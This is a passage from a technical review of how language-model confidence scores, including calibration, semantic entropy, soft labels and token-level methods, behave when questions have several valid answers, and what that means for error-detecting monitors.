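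Temperature scaling, a popular correction, looked less effective by these measures than by ECE. It divides every logit by the same number before the softmax, and a number above 1 flattens the distribution. With logits of 2 and 0, for example, the peak probability is 0.88, and dividing both by 2 lowers it to 0.73. Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but it cut the average TVD only from 0.26 to 0.22. It reduced the number of items with very large errors, but also the number that the model had matched almost perfectly.

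### Calibrating against the whole vote

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, kept ECE but computed it against labels drawn at random from the human votes. They showed that fitting temperature scaling to majority labels favours a temperature that is too low. If 70% of people choose a label, majority voting discards the other 30% of votes, so the loss keeps falling as the model's confidence in that label approaches 1. With labels from individual annotators, the loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.7.

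They first demonstrated this with artificial data in three clusters, where only the middle one was ambiguous, with a 70/30 split. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE against majority labels from 0.033 to 0.011, so a developer who checked only this result would have concluded that the correction had worked. But it raised the ECE against randomly drawn labels from 0.063 to 0.096.

On ChaosNLI, they fitted the corrections on half of the 3,113 items and tested them on the other half. The figures below are expected calibration error (ECE) against randomly drawn human labels.

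| Correction | RoBERTa-Large | DeBERTa-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.278 | 0.360 |
| Temperature fitted to majority labels | 0.106 | 0.116 |
| More flexible correction fitted to majority labels | 0.116 | 0.127 |
| Temperature fitted to one random vote per item | 0.028 | 0.032 |
| More flexible correction fitted to soft labels | 0.026 | 0.032 |

The flexible correction has the same form in both of its rows, so the improvement must come from the labels. A single vote per item was enough because a random vote has the right value on average, and the errors cancel out over more than a thousand items. One vote per item was also enough on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with about 51 human labels each, where it cut an image classifier's ECE from 0.043 to about 0.015.

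This is easy to do, and it makes a stated confidence of 0.7 mean that about 70% of people would agree, as a user would expect. It does much less to help a monitor identify ambiguous items, because a single temperature lowers confidence on every item, including those on which people agree completely. Tao and colleagues even got most of the benefit without any information about disagreement. They moved a little probability from each majority label to all the labels equally, in proportion to the model's average doubt, and this lowered the ECE on ChaosNLI to 0.042 for RoBERTa-Large and 0.027 for DeBERTa-v3. Their correction adds no information about which sentences divide people.

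### Human and synthetic soft labels in training

Developers can also train a model on soft labels. Earlier studies had found that this improves accuracy, but collecting many votes also corrects wrong labels, so it was unclear whether the soft labels or the corrections helped. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) separated the two effects using images of digits. Some came from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Others came from a set of deliberately ambiguous images, whose creators had blended pairs of digits and labelled the results using the output of an existing digit classifier.

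For each image, an average of six people answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. The label most people chose differed from the original label for about 3% of the MNIST images and about 33% of the ambiguous ones. Pavlovic and colleagues then trained three small networks on the original labels, the new majority labels and the human soft labels.

On ambiguous images that divided the annotators, correcting the majority label raised accuracy by 0.7 to 4.4 percentage points, and switching from majority to soft labels added another 4.4 to 6.3 points. On images from the same set that all annotators interpreted the same way, the correction added 9.0 to 14.8 points, and soft labels added another 4.0 to 7.1.

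Soft labels had a bigger effect on how closely the networks matched the human votes. On disputed ambiguous images, the KL divergence from the human distribution for LeNet, the most accurate of the three networks, was 1.61 after training on the synthetic labels, 0.91 with majority labels and 0.48 with human soft labels.

The synthetic labels were also soft, and the networks learned them easily, but the networks' confidence was almost unrelated to human uncertainty. In one network, its correlation with the share of unsure annotators was −0.10, compared with −0.72 after training on human soft labels. A classifier's softmax output was therefore no substitute for human votes, at least for these images. Pavlovic and colleagues caution that results from small networks and digits may not apply to language. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites a finding by Kulmizev and colleagues that when language models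 are used as annotators, their label distributions only partly match human disagreement.

### When disagreement is a mistake

Annotators can disagree about an item that is not ambiguous, because some misread the instructions, click the wrong button, or do not try. If 5 of 100 people choose an odd label, the vote shares are the same whether those 5 found a rare but reasonable reading or were careless.

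Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, devised a way to tell annotation errors from valid disagreement. Four annotators labelled 500 ChaosNLI items and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label they chose. At least a month later, each annotator judged whether every explanation, including their own, made sense, without being shown who had written it. The researchers counted a label as an error if no annotator who had given it still accepted their own explanation. They used Plank's term "human label variation" only for labels that differ for valid reasons.

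Of the 878 different labels that the items had received, 129 (about 15%) turned out to be errors. Removing them lowered the average number of labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50, so a good deal of disagreement remained. People had disagreed about these items from the start, and the error rate on ordinary items could be quite different.

One clear error involved a passage about Jesuits who made little effort to convert people in Asia. An annotator gave the label "true" to the hypothesis that the Jesuits helped to convert local residents, with an unrelated explanation about a speaker who does not understand. All four annotators later rejected this annotation, including the one who had written it.

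In a harder case, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator labeled this a contradiction because 5 cents is not $5. That annotator later withdrew the label, but two of the other three accepted it. The label is an error under the researchers' rule but would be valid if the other annotators decided. Accepting only labels that a majority of the other annotators approved would have left 1.28 labels per item. The amount of ambiguity found in a dataset therefore depends partly on who decides whether a label is valid.

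People may also disagree because they do not know the answer. If 60 of 100 people name Canberra as the capital of Australia and 40 name Sydney, the soft label is (0.6, 0.4), although the question is clear and only Canberra is right. The votes then include the annotators' epistemic uncertainty. Human votes are a good reference for ambiguity when the task asks for a judgement that any competent reader can make, such as how a sentence might continue, but a poor one when it asks for facts that many people do not know.

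### How people and models continue a text

Psycholinguists have long used the cloze task, in which people guess the next word of an unfinished text. The Provo corpus applies it to 55 English passages from news, science and fiction, each about 50 words long. About 40 people supplied one next word for each of 2,687 prefixes of these passages, so each prefix has a soft label over next words.

In *Predict the Next Word*, Ilia and Aziz (2024) compared these answers with those of three older models: GPT-2, BLOOM-176B and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. Because the models produce tokens rather than whole words, they sampled text from each model and kept the first complete word. They sampled 1,000 words per prefix from GPT-2 and 40 from each of the two larger models, which they tested on only some of the prefixes. For a human baseline, they split the people who had continued each prefix into two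 groups and compared the two groups' answers.

| System | Average TVD from people | ECE against the word in the passage | ECE against people's most popular word |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second group of people | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| BLOOM-176B | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| ChatGPT | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

By the last column, every model is better calibrated than people are at predicting each other's next words. This is the same flaw in majority-based calibration, and it is worse here because people disagree much more about next words than about the labels in ChaosNLI.

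The ECE in the middle column is measured against the word in the passage. That word is one person's choice, much like a random annotator's vote, so this ECE does not penalise a model for spreading its probability. GPT-2 had an excellent ECE of 0.02, yet its TVD from people's choices was 0.64. Over many prefixes, its peak probability closely matched how often its top word was right, but its distribution at a given prefix was usually far from the human one.

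Small groups from the same population differ by chance, which can produce a human baseline as high as 0.42. If 20 words were equally likely and two groups of 20 people each drew from them, the average TVD between the groups would be about 0.51. The models' distances are therefore best compared with the human baseline instead of zero. Ilia and Aziz estimated GPT-2's shortfall by replacing some of its distributions with human ones. They had to replace about 60% before the distances looked like those between people.

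GPT-2 did fairly well where grammar left few options, such as after a verb that requires a certain preposition. It did worst at the open prefixes, where people varied most. The pattern was similar when the researchers compared parts of speech, or groups of words with related meanings, instead of exact words, so synonyms do not explain the gap.

TVD, like the KL divergence, can be large even when a model makes no errors. When Ilia and Aziz scored the corpus's full set of human answers against its own most popular word, the ECE was 0.60, so on average about 40% of people chose that word. A program that always wrote the most popular word would have no variety and would hardly ever write an unsuitable word, but its average TVD from people would be about 0.60, only slightly lower than GPT-2's. Measuring the total probability that a model gives to valid answers avoids this problem, but 40 people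 will not supply every valid word.

Nair and Oh (2026) examined these limits of the human data in *Clozing the Gap*. With 40 answers, the smallest nonzero share a word can have is 1 in 40, and a word that 2% of the population would choose is missing from the sample about 45% of the time. Each person also gives only one answer, which does not show what other words they half expected. In most of the reading-time data they analysed, GPT-2's probabilities predicted how long people spent on a word better than the cloze answers did, partly because the probabilities had finer resolution. Some of the difference between models and people therefore comes from the coarseness of the human sample.

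### Too flat before instruction tuning, too peaked after it

Models can give a word either more or less probability than the share of people who choose it. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) tested Pythia models, which have not been trained as assistants, on 3,085 unfinished sentences with at least 100 human answers each. The best-fitting model gave a probability of only about 0.25 to words that 75% of people chose. Larger models came closer to people's choices, but the largest one tested had only 2.8 billion parameters.

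Some of this gap arises because people who see a sentence with one blank at the end tend to finish it, while a model can predict a word that needs more words after it. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", people most often supplied "hive", and "new" was among the top five tokens of a smaller Pythia model. Even so, a monitor that treated a peak probability of 0.25 as a sign of widespread ambiguity would be wrong about a sentence where three quarters of people agree on the next word.

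Instruction tuning, which makes a text predictor follow requests and can also harm calibration, tends to have the opposite effect. *Learning to vary* (Groot, Lacunes and Ilia, 2025) found that Mistral-7B-Instruct had an average TVD of 0.81 from people on Provo and produced too little variety. The study tested whether training on many human continuations would help. For each training prefix, the model saw every word people had supplied, as often as they had supplied it. The study held out whole passages for testing and averaged results over three training runs.

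| Version of Mistral-7B-Instruct | Average TVD from people | Share of correct answers to single-answer questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Trained on the original passages | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| Trained on people's most popular word | 0.56 | not tested |
| Trained on all the human words | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Human baseline | 0.44 | – |

Training on all the human words closed most of the gap to the human baseline. Training on only the most popular word for each prefix produced about four fifths of this gain, so much of it came from learning what people usually write. In a separate test with GPT-2, 16 answers per prefix worked almost as well as all 40.

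The last column comes from 55 questions with one right answer, which the researchers had turned into unfinished sentences, such as one about the first country to invade Poland in the Second World War. They sampled 40 answers to each and counted how many matched. Training with multiple answers lowered the figure from 0.59 to 0.13, but ordinary training on the same passages had already lowered it to 0.23, so nearly 80% of the drop occurred without multiple answers. Groot and colleagues call the test preliminary and do not rule out other causes.

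Still, the result matters for a monitor, because the share of matching samples estimates the probability the model assigns to the right answer. On these questions, that probability fell to about 0.13 on average. As the model's spread became a better guide to open prefixes over the same training, its confidence became a worse guide to facts it had often been able to state.

### Evidence from newer models

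Nobody appears to have published the Provo comparison for the leading models of 2026. Related tests suggest that recent assistants still vary much less than people. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models, including versions of GPT-6, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8, for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a tree", running each prompt eight times per model. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers to the tree prompt, whereas 31% of people name it first.

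In the 20 categories where Parikh could compare models with people, the most common answer accounted for 69% of the models' answers on average and 36% of people's. Pooling models with different favourites can only lower the top share, so a typical single model must be at least this concentrated. The comparison is loose because the people were American undergraduates from around 2004 who listed many examples, of which Parikh used the first. Naming a tree is also a different task from continuing a passage.

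Parikh also followed one open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, through its training. The entropy of its answers averaged 2.21 nats before instruction tuning, 0.94 after the first stage of tuning and 0.76 at the end. Part of the first drop came from the model learning to answer the prompt at all, but the downward direction is consistent with the Pythia and Mistral results.

In *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?*, Qiu, Brisebois and Sun (2025) tried to restore the variety by having models play particular people. They gave 34 models the age, education and word count of each of 106 people who had listed words beginning with F. Together, the people produced 476 different words. The most varied set of model answers that met the researchers' criteria contained 226 and came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models were often less varied than older ones, and mixing answers from several models did not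 reach the human level either.

Making models better at predicting text may not close the gap. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) reports that models' fit to human reading data improves at first as they get better at predicting words, and argues that models of human prediction should be less capable than today's.

An assistant with peaked answers, such as one that says "oak" nearly every time it is asked to name a tree, will not set off a monitor's false alarms on such questions. But its high confidence no longer shows that a question has only one answer, and small changes in wording can change that confidence a lot. When Parikh asked for a gemstone, 30% of the answers were "diamond", but the share was 88% when the wording was "a precious stone", although the valid answers had hardly changed.

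### Using human choices to check a monitor

Human answers are most useful before deployment, as a reference for testing a confidence score. Suppose a developer collects 40 human continuations for each of several hundred prompts that any competent reader can continue. If people nearly all agree on a prompt but the model's peak probability is low, ambiguity is an unlikely explanation, and the developer has good reason to suspect that the model lacks something people know. When people's answers vary too, a good model should have a low peak probability, so an alarm from a monitor is probably false.

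Even then, the developer has to check which words the model predicts as well as how much its predictions vary, because the predictions may vary as much as people's choices do and still be unsuitable.

A soft label also cannot show how a model arrived at a matching distribution. If people split 50/50 between two labels on an item, a model that understands both readings may output 0.5 for each, but so may an untrained model that does this for every item. The TVD is zero in both cases. Only a comparison over many items can distinguish the two models, because the human split changes to 90/10 or 20/80 while the untrained model's output stays the same.

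A monitor in use has no set of human answers to each new prompt. The model's own spread is an unreliable estimate of how much people would vary, because it is too wide in some base models and too narrow in many assistants. The monitor would need a separate estimate of human variation, made from the text of the question or from other information inside the model. Researchers could then test that estimate against the human answers collected in annotation studies.

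## Sampling studies: confidence after answers are grouped by meaning

A model's confidence can be low simply because the same answer can be worded in many ways. A monitor can remove this harmless cause without human answers by having the model answer the same question several times and grouping the answers that mean the same thing. Only differences in meaning then count as uncertainty, though these still include differences between valid answers.

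### How semantic entropy works

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty*. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed it further in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, which appeared in *Nature*. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question from one model. Both studies used ten in their main tests.
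2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that neither can be true without the other.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group.
4. Compute the entropy of the group probabilities.

If a system does not provide token probabilities, each group's share of the samples can serve as its probability. Farquhar and colleagues found that this version worked about as well as the one that uses token probabilities.

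A second model judges whether one answer entails another. Kuhn and colleagues used a small model trained for natural language inference, while Farquhar and colleagues mostly used GPT-3.5. The model needs the question as well as the answers, because the word "Paris" entails nothing unless it is read as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand, and their model's judgments matched theirs in more than 92% of cases.

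Suppose the ten samples for this question are "Paris" five times, "It's Paris" three times and "The capital is Paris" twice. If each wording counts separately, the entropy is 1.03 nats. After grouping by meaning, all ten samples fall into one group with probability 1, so the semantic entropy is 0.

Grouping answers by meaning removes the entropy due to wording but keeps the entropy due to real disagreement. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, and grouping lowers the entropy from 0.94 to 0.33 nats. If the second answer were "Rome", no two answers would share a meaning and the entropy would stay at 0.94.

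### How well it predicts errors

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a language model with 30 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and on CoQA, whose questions are about a passage given to the model. Semantic entropy predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. On TriviaQA, the ten samples had an average of 3.89 different meanings when the model's answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. The number of meanings alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.79.

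Farquhar and colleagues averaged results for one-sentence answers over 30 combinations of models and datasets. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.698 for a method that asks the model whether its own answer is true.

Grouping helps less when answers are short, since their wording varies less. In *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models*, Cao, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) compared many scores on short answers from six open models. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.84, while plain sequence probability had 0.86 to 0.89. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, semantic entropy was slightly better than sequence probability for all six models.

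### What remains after grouping

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name the right protein variant on some tries and a similar wrong one on others. Semantic entropy measures only the arbitrariness, which is a good sign of error when a question has one right answer.

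Suppose someone asks for an animal that lives in the desert, and ten samples give camel three times, scorpion three times, fennec fox twice and rattlesnake twice. None of these entails another, so there are four groups with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. All ten answers are correct, but the semantic entropy is 1.37 nats, the same as without grouping.

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes semantic entropy as suitable for tasks with multiple valid answers. This is true if "multiple answers" means several ways to word one answer. An example in the same paper shows the limits of the claim. A model asked for the capital of Canada answers "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver" and "The answer is Toronto". All four answers are wrong, and their semantic entropy is 1.04 nats. The same four answers would all be right, with the same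 semantic entropy, if the model had been asked to name a large Canadian city.

Farquhar and colleagues say that their analysis does not distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. They encountered this problem when they tested biographies written by GPT-4. If the model rewrote a sentence several times, one version might describe the person's family and another their profession. Both could be true, but they would fall into different groups.

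They addressed this by asking narrower questions. They split the biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims, 45 of which were false, and for each claim had a model write questions that the claim would answer. They then sampled new answers to these questions and averaged the semantic entropies. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. The main source of error was questions that did not address the point of the claim.

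A monitor could treat the desert animals in a similar way. After the model answers "scorpion", the monitor could sample several answers to the question "Do scorpions live in the desert?" This question has one right answer, so disagreement among the samples would again be a sign of missing knowledge. The method would require extra model calls, and it would still miss mistakes that the model makes every time.

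Sampling methods generally miss mistakes that a model makes consistently. *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out that five samples with the same wrong meaning have a semantic entropy of 0. In some datasets, the answer was wrong in nearly half of the cases where all the samples agreed. *Semantic Energy* concludes that semantic entropy captures only aleatoric uncertainty, whereas Farquhar and colleagues present it as a way to detect errors caused by missing knowledge. Tomov and colleagues' impossibility result also applies to semantic entropy, so neither description holds in general.

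### Mistakes in grouping and sampling

Semantic entropy can also be too high when the judge separates answers that belong together. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave the year 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The exact date entails the year, but the year does not entail the date, so the algorithm treated them as different answers and wrongly flagged a confabulation.

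Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) argue in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* that poor comparisons between answers are the main weakness of these methods. They gave standard entailment models 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." The models' similarity scores averaged only 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. A general-purpose model for comparing sentences made the opposite mistake, and its scores averaged 0.91 for contradictory answers that differed only in the key fact.

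They therefore trained a small model to compare answers to a given question. Using it to group the answers raised the average AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.610 to 0.726 across 18 combinations of models and datasets. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) also replaces the entailment judge, grouping answers by the distance between numerical representations of their meaning. Both methods still compute entropy over the groups, so even a perfect comparison of meanings would put camels and scorpions in separate groups.

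Hoche and colleagues assume in their training data that any two correct answers to a question have the same meaning. This is reasonable for the capital of France, but for the desert question it would teach the model that "camel" and "scorpion" are equivalent. A model that learned to group all valid answers this way would be very useful to a monitor, but it would have to judge which answers are correct, which takes knowledge of deserts as well as of language.

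Sampling also shows only part of the distribution. *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and Fukuda, 2025) gives an example in which a model is asked where the Sistine Chapel is. The sampled answers are "vatican", with a probability of 0.48, and "vatican city", with 0.32. The other 0.20 belongs to answers that never came up. Semantic entropy rescales the probabilities of the observed groups to add up to 1, so if both answers are in one group, the entropy is 0 and the missing 0.20 has no effect.

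Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues used this missing probability alone as a score. On 500 TriviaQA questions, it predicted errors about as well as ordinary entropy, even with a single sample. But it has the same problem with open questions. If a model gives equal probability to 20 desert animals, ten samples can include at most ten of them, so at least half of the probability is missing. The semantic entropy of the ten samples cannot exceed ln 10, or 2.30 nats, although the true value is 3.00.

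### Why grouped confidence can be calibrated

Some monitors need a probability that an answer is right, and the share of samples in the largest group is a natural candidate. If 35 of 50 sampled answers mean "Paris", this share is 0.7. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) calls it the semantic confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if, among questions with a semantic confidence of 0.7, the most common answer is correct about 70% of the time.

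The theory starts with a collapsing function, which is any rule that assigns each possible answer to a group. For a maths problem, it can group answers by their final number. For trivia, another language model shortened each answer and marked which short answers matched.

It is not obvious why a model trained only to predict tokens should be calibrated over such groups. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it through the training loss. Imagine that a model has a semantic confidence of 0.7 on many questions but is right on only 60% of them. One could improve it by multiplying the probability of every answer in the largest group by 0.6/0.7 and that of every other answer by 0.4/0.3. The average loss would then fall by:

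0.6 ln(0.6 / 0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4 / 0.3) = 0.023 nats

They proved that a model is perfectly calibrated for a given collapsing function if and only if no adjustment of this kind can lower its loss. Training reduces the loss, so it should remove miscalibration wherever the adjustment is easy to learn.

The model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely overall, it has to change the probabilities of first tokens such as "Paris", "It" and "The". But "The" could begin "The capital is Paris" or "The capital is Lyon". The model can make the right change only if it can estimate, before it begins, how likely it is to end up with each answer, though it does not need to know which answer is correct.

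This implies that a model should be semantically calibrated if it can predict its own spread of answers from the question alone, a condition that researchers can test. Nakkiran and colleagues fully proved only the link between calibration and loss. They proved weaker versions of two other claims, that training finds all the easy improvements and that this condition makes the adjustment easy, so the theory depends heavily on experiments.

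### Instruction tuning and chain-of-thought

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on open models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions, and sampled 50 answers to each question. Some of the models were base models, trained only to predict text, and others were instruction-tuned. The prompts asked for a short answer, a full sentence or, for maths, chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

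| Model | Style of answer | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Short answer or one sentence | Well calibrated |
| Base | Chain-of-thought | Underconfident |
| Instruction-tuned | Short answer or one sentence | Often overconfident |
| Instruction-tuned | Chain-of-thought | Underconfident on easier maths, overconfident on harder maths |

Base models were well calibrated whether they answered in a word or a sentence, as the theory predicts. Larger or more accurate base models were no better calibrated than the others in these two styles.

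How much instruction tuning harms calibration depends on the training method. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version trained to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated. A third version, also trained with direct preference optimisation, was much worse calibrated. This method trains a model to favour the answers that people or other models prefer. Imitation uses the same loss as ordinary text prediction, so the theory still applies to it, whereas preference training uses a different loss.

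Training for reward can make a model overconfident. Suppose a model's best answer to a certain kind of question is right 60% of the time, and its only alternative is right the other 40%. If it gives the answers in those proportions, it is calibrated and earns a reward on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the questions. If it always gives the best answer, it earns a reward on 60% of them, but its semantic confidence is then 1, so a monitor can no longer tell from that confidence that the answer is uncertain.

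Chain-of-thought breaks the theory's condition, because a model often cannot predict its final answer to a hard problem before working through it. When base models solved school maths problems this way, their most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was much lower than its accuracy. For example, 25 of 50 attempts might reach the right number while the others make different mistakes. A monitor that treats this confidence of 0.5 as a 50% risk of error would raise a false alarm, even though the problem has only one right answer.

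To test the condition more directly, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to five base models to predict each model's spread of final answers from the question. The add-ons did badly for chain-of-thought answers and for the smallest model's full-sentence answers, which were also the cases with poor calibration. This fits the theory, though the comparison covers only 15 combinations of model and answer style, all on one maths dataset.

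The good results for base models do not necessarily carry over to today's assistants, because nearly all of them have gone through preference or reward training and many reason before they answer. Developers can recalibrate these models with temperature scaling. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) tested seven ways to define confidence over answers grouped by meaning, and temperature scaling improved all of them.

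### Why calibration does not explain one doubtful answer

As with the calibrated X-ray model, even if semantic confidence were perfectly calibrated, a monitor could not use it to determine why confidence is low on a particular question. Suppose a model has a semantic confidence of 0.5 on each of 200 questions. For 100 of them, there are two valid answers but the answer key lists only one, and the model's most common answer matches the key on 50. The other 100 have a single right answer, and the model's most common answer is right on 50.

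The model is perfectly calibrated on both halves, but a user who accepts any valid answer would find all of the first 100 answers correct and only 50 of the second 100.

A more complete answer key would not solve this. If the key listed every valid answer, the model would be right on 150 of the 200 questions and would look underconfident. Raising its confidence from 0.5 to 0.75 would restore calibration on average, but 0.75 would be too low for the first half of the questions and too high for the second.

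Calibration measured on one kind of question also may not hold on another. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because its questions are unlike the text models train on. On such questions, a model may repeat a popular error in nearly every sample.

### Using the meanings of candidate tokens

Sampling ten answers takes much longer than generating one. Some researchers therefore examine the meanings of the candidates for each token, which requires only one answer.

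Cao and colleagues add up the probabilities of candidate tokens with similar meanings. They first sort a model's vocabulary into 16,000 clusters, using the model's internal numerical representations of tokens. If the model writes "TV", which had a probability of 0.5, and "television" had a probability of 0.4, the method counts 0.9. The uncertainty of the whole answer is 1 minus the product of these sums.

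This score had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in all 18 comparisons, and it beat plain sequence probability by 0.01 to 0.06. The clustering ignores context, so a word with two meanings can be grouped with the wrong words. The method also excludes numbers, because two numbers can have similar representations without being equal. It corrects for synonyms, but it would normally keep two different desert animals in separate clusters.

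*Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) has the more ambitious aim of isolating epistemic uncertainty by checking whether the candidate tokens contradict each other. If a model writing a price splits its probability between "699" and "499", it is probably uncertain about the price itself, whereas a split between "an" and "the" leaves only the wording in doubt.

An earlier method, Claim Conditioned Probability, uses an entailment model for such comparisons, which is slow. Kernel Token Contradiction (KTC) uses word statistics from Wikipedia instead. For each candidate, it lists the few tokens that most often appear directly before or after it. Two candidates with similar neighbours can usually take each other's place in a sentence, and KTC treats this as a sign that they conflict. The non-contradiction score of two candidates is:

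w = 1 − (number of shared neighbours / length of the shorter list)

If each list has four tokens and three are shared, the score is 0.25, which means a strong conflict. If one candidate is the beginning of the other, the score is 1, because the model can still add the missing part.

KTC then combines these scores with the model's probabilities for the 24 most likely tokens. It treats these tokens as a network, in which a higher score means a stronger link, and uses a formula for the spread of heat to measure how closely they are connected. The result is a matrix, and KTC is the entropy of its eigenvalues after they are scaled to add up to 1. KTC equals the tokens' ordinary entropy if they all conflict and is close to 0 if none of them do.

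The following table shows the effect in a simplified case. Two candidates have a probability of 0.5 each, the other 22 have almost none, and within each row every pair has the same non-contradiction score. Ordinary entropy would be 0.69 nats in every row. The scores are averages that Dentan and colleagues measured for different kinds of word pairs, and the last column is calculated from their formula with a typical heat parameter of 0.3.

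| Kind of word pair | Non-contradiction score | KTC (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.860 | 0.11 |
| Animals | 0.825 | 0.13 |
| European countries | 0.475 | 0.53 |
| Months | 0.238 | 0.68 |

Dentan and colleagues tested KTC on 9,359 factual claims by 16 models in four languages. Its best AUROC was 0.680, between 0.673 for ordinary token entropy and 0.691 for Claim Conditioned Probability. KTC performed better relative to both methods at the strictest thresholds, which catch at most a fifth of the false claims. On average, 78% of the claims it flagged there were false, compared with 70% for token entropy and 69% for Claim Conditioned Probability. On a larger set of claims with automatic labels, KTC no longer outperformed Claim Conditioned Probability but still outperformed token entropy.

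KTC also ran quickly on an ordinary processor, adding less than 6% to the time the models took to write their answers. Most of its information still comes from the probabilities. Across all thresholds, Dentan and colleagues measured an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.404 with the contradiction scores alone, 0.452 with the probabilities alone and 0.476 with both.

They did not test questions with several valid answers. Suppose a user asks for a month with 31 days and the model's answers are split between "January" and "March", which are both right. Months have very similar neighbours on Wikipedia, so the scores in the table suggest that KTC would treat the two answers as a contradiction and remove almost none of the entropy. The same would happen, to a lesser degree, if the user asked for a country that borders Switzerland and the answers were split between "France" and "Germany".

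Desert animals would probably cause fewer false alarms, since pairs of animals have a high non-contradiction score. But KTC's contradiction scores depend on the two words and not on the question, so it would discount uncertainty just as much if only one animal were right. For example, the Soviet Union sent a dog into orbit in November 1957. If a model split its probability between "dog" and "monkey" when asked which animal it was, KTC would count most of that uncertainty as harmless, even though the model would be uncertain about a fact.

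## Controlled experiments: questions with one valid answer and with several

Researchers can measure how much multiple valid answers weaken a model's confidence as a predictor of errors by comparing similar questions with one valid answer and with several. Four studies since 2024 have done this. One concluded that the usual confidence scores stay useful, another that they become little better than guessing, and the other two had results in between. Three of the four started from the same set of questions, so subject matter cannot explain much of the disagreement.

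### One question in three versions

Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024), in *MAQA*, put together that set, whose questions call for a list of answers. One of them asks who judged the first season of the television show *Britain's Got Talent*. For *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda and colleagues took 592 of these questions and had GPT-5 write three new versions of each:

- The single-answer version has extra clues, so only one answer from the list is still right.
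- The version with output variability accepts any one answer from the list, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War."
- The version with input ambiguity lacks a detail that is needed to answer it.

One single-answer question is about an Indo-Aryan language from the Jammu region that gained official recognition in India in 2003, and the answer is Dogri. The unclear version mentions only "that region", so the right response is to ask which region the user means.

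Graduate students checked every question. They edited 218 of the unclear ones because GPT-5 tended to remove too much or too little context. They discarded any triplet with an unusable question, which left 539.

Earlier datasets used different questions for each kind of uncertainty. The triplets keep the topic and answer length about the same across versions, although the versions are not equally hard. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, correctly answered 69% of the single-answer questions and 76% of those with several valid answers. GPT-4.1 correctly answered 95% and 92%, respectively.

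### How sixteen scores performed

Goloburda and colleagues tested 16 scores on five models. Some scores use token probabilities, some use agreement among sampled answers, and some combine the two. Stated confidence is the probability the model gives that its answer is right when it sees the question and that answer again. Semantic density measures how much of the sampled answers' probability belongs to answers close in meaning to the model's main answer.

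The table shows the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), averaged over the five models, for six of the scores.

| Score | One valid answer | Several valid answers | One valid answer, mixed with unclear questions | All three versions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 | 0.401 |
| Number of different meanings | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 | 0.308 |
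| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

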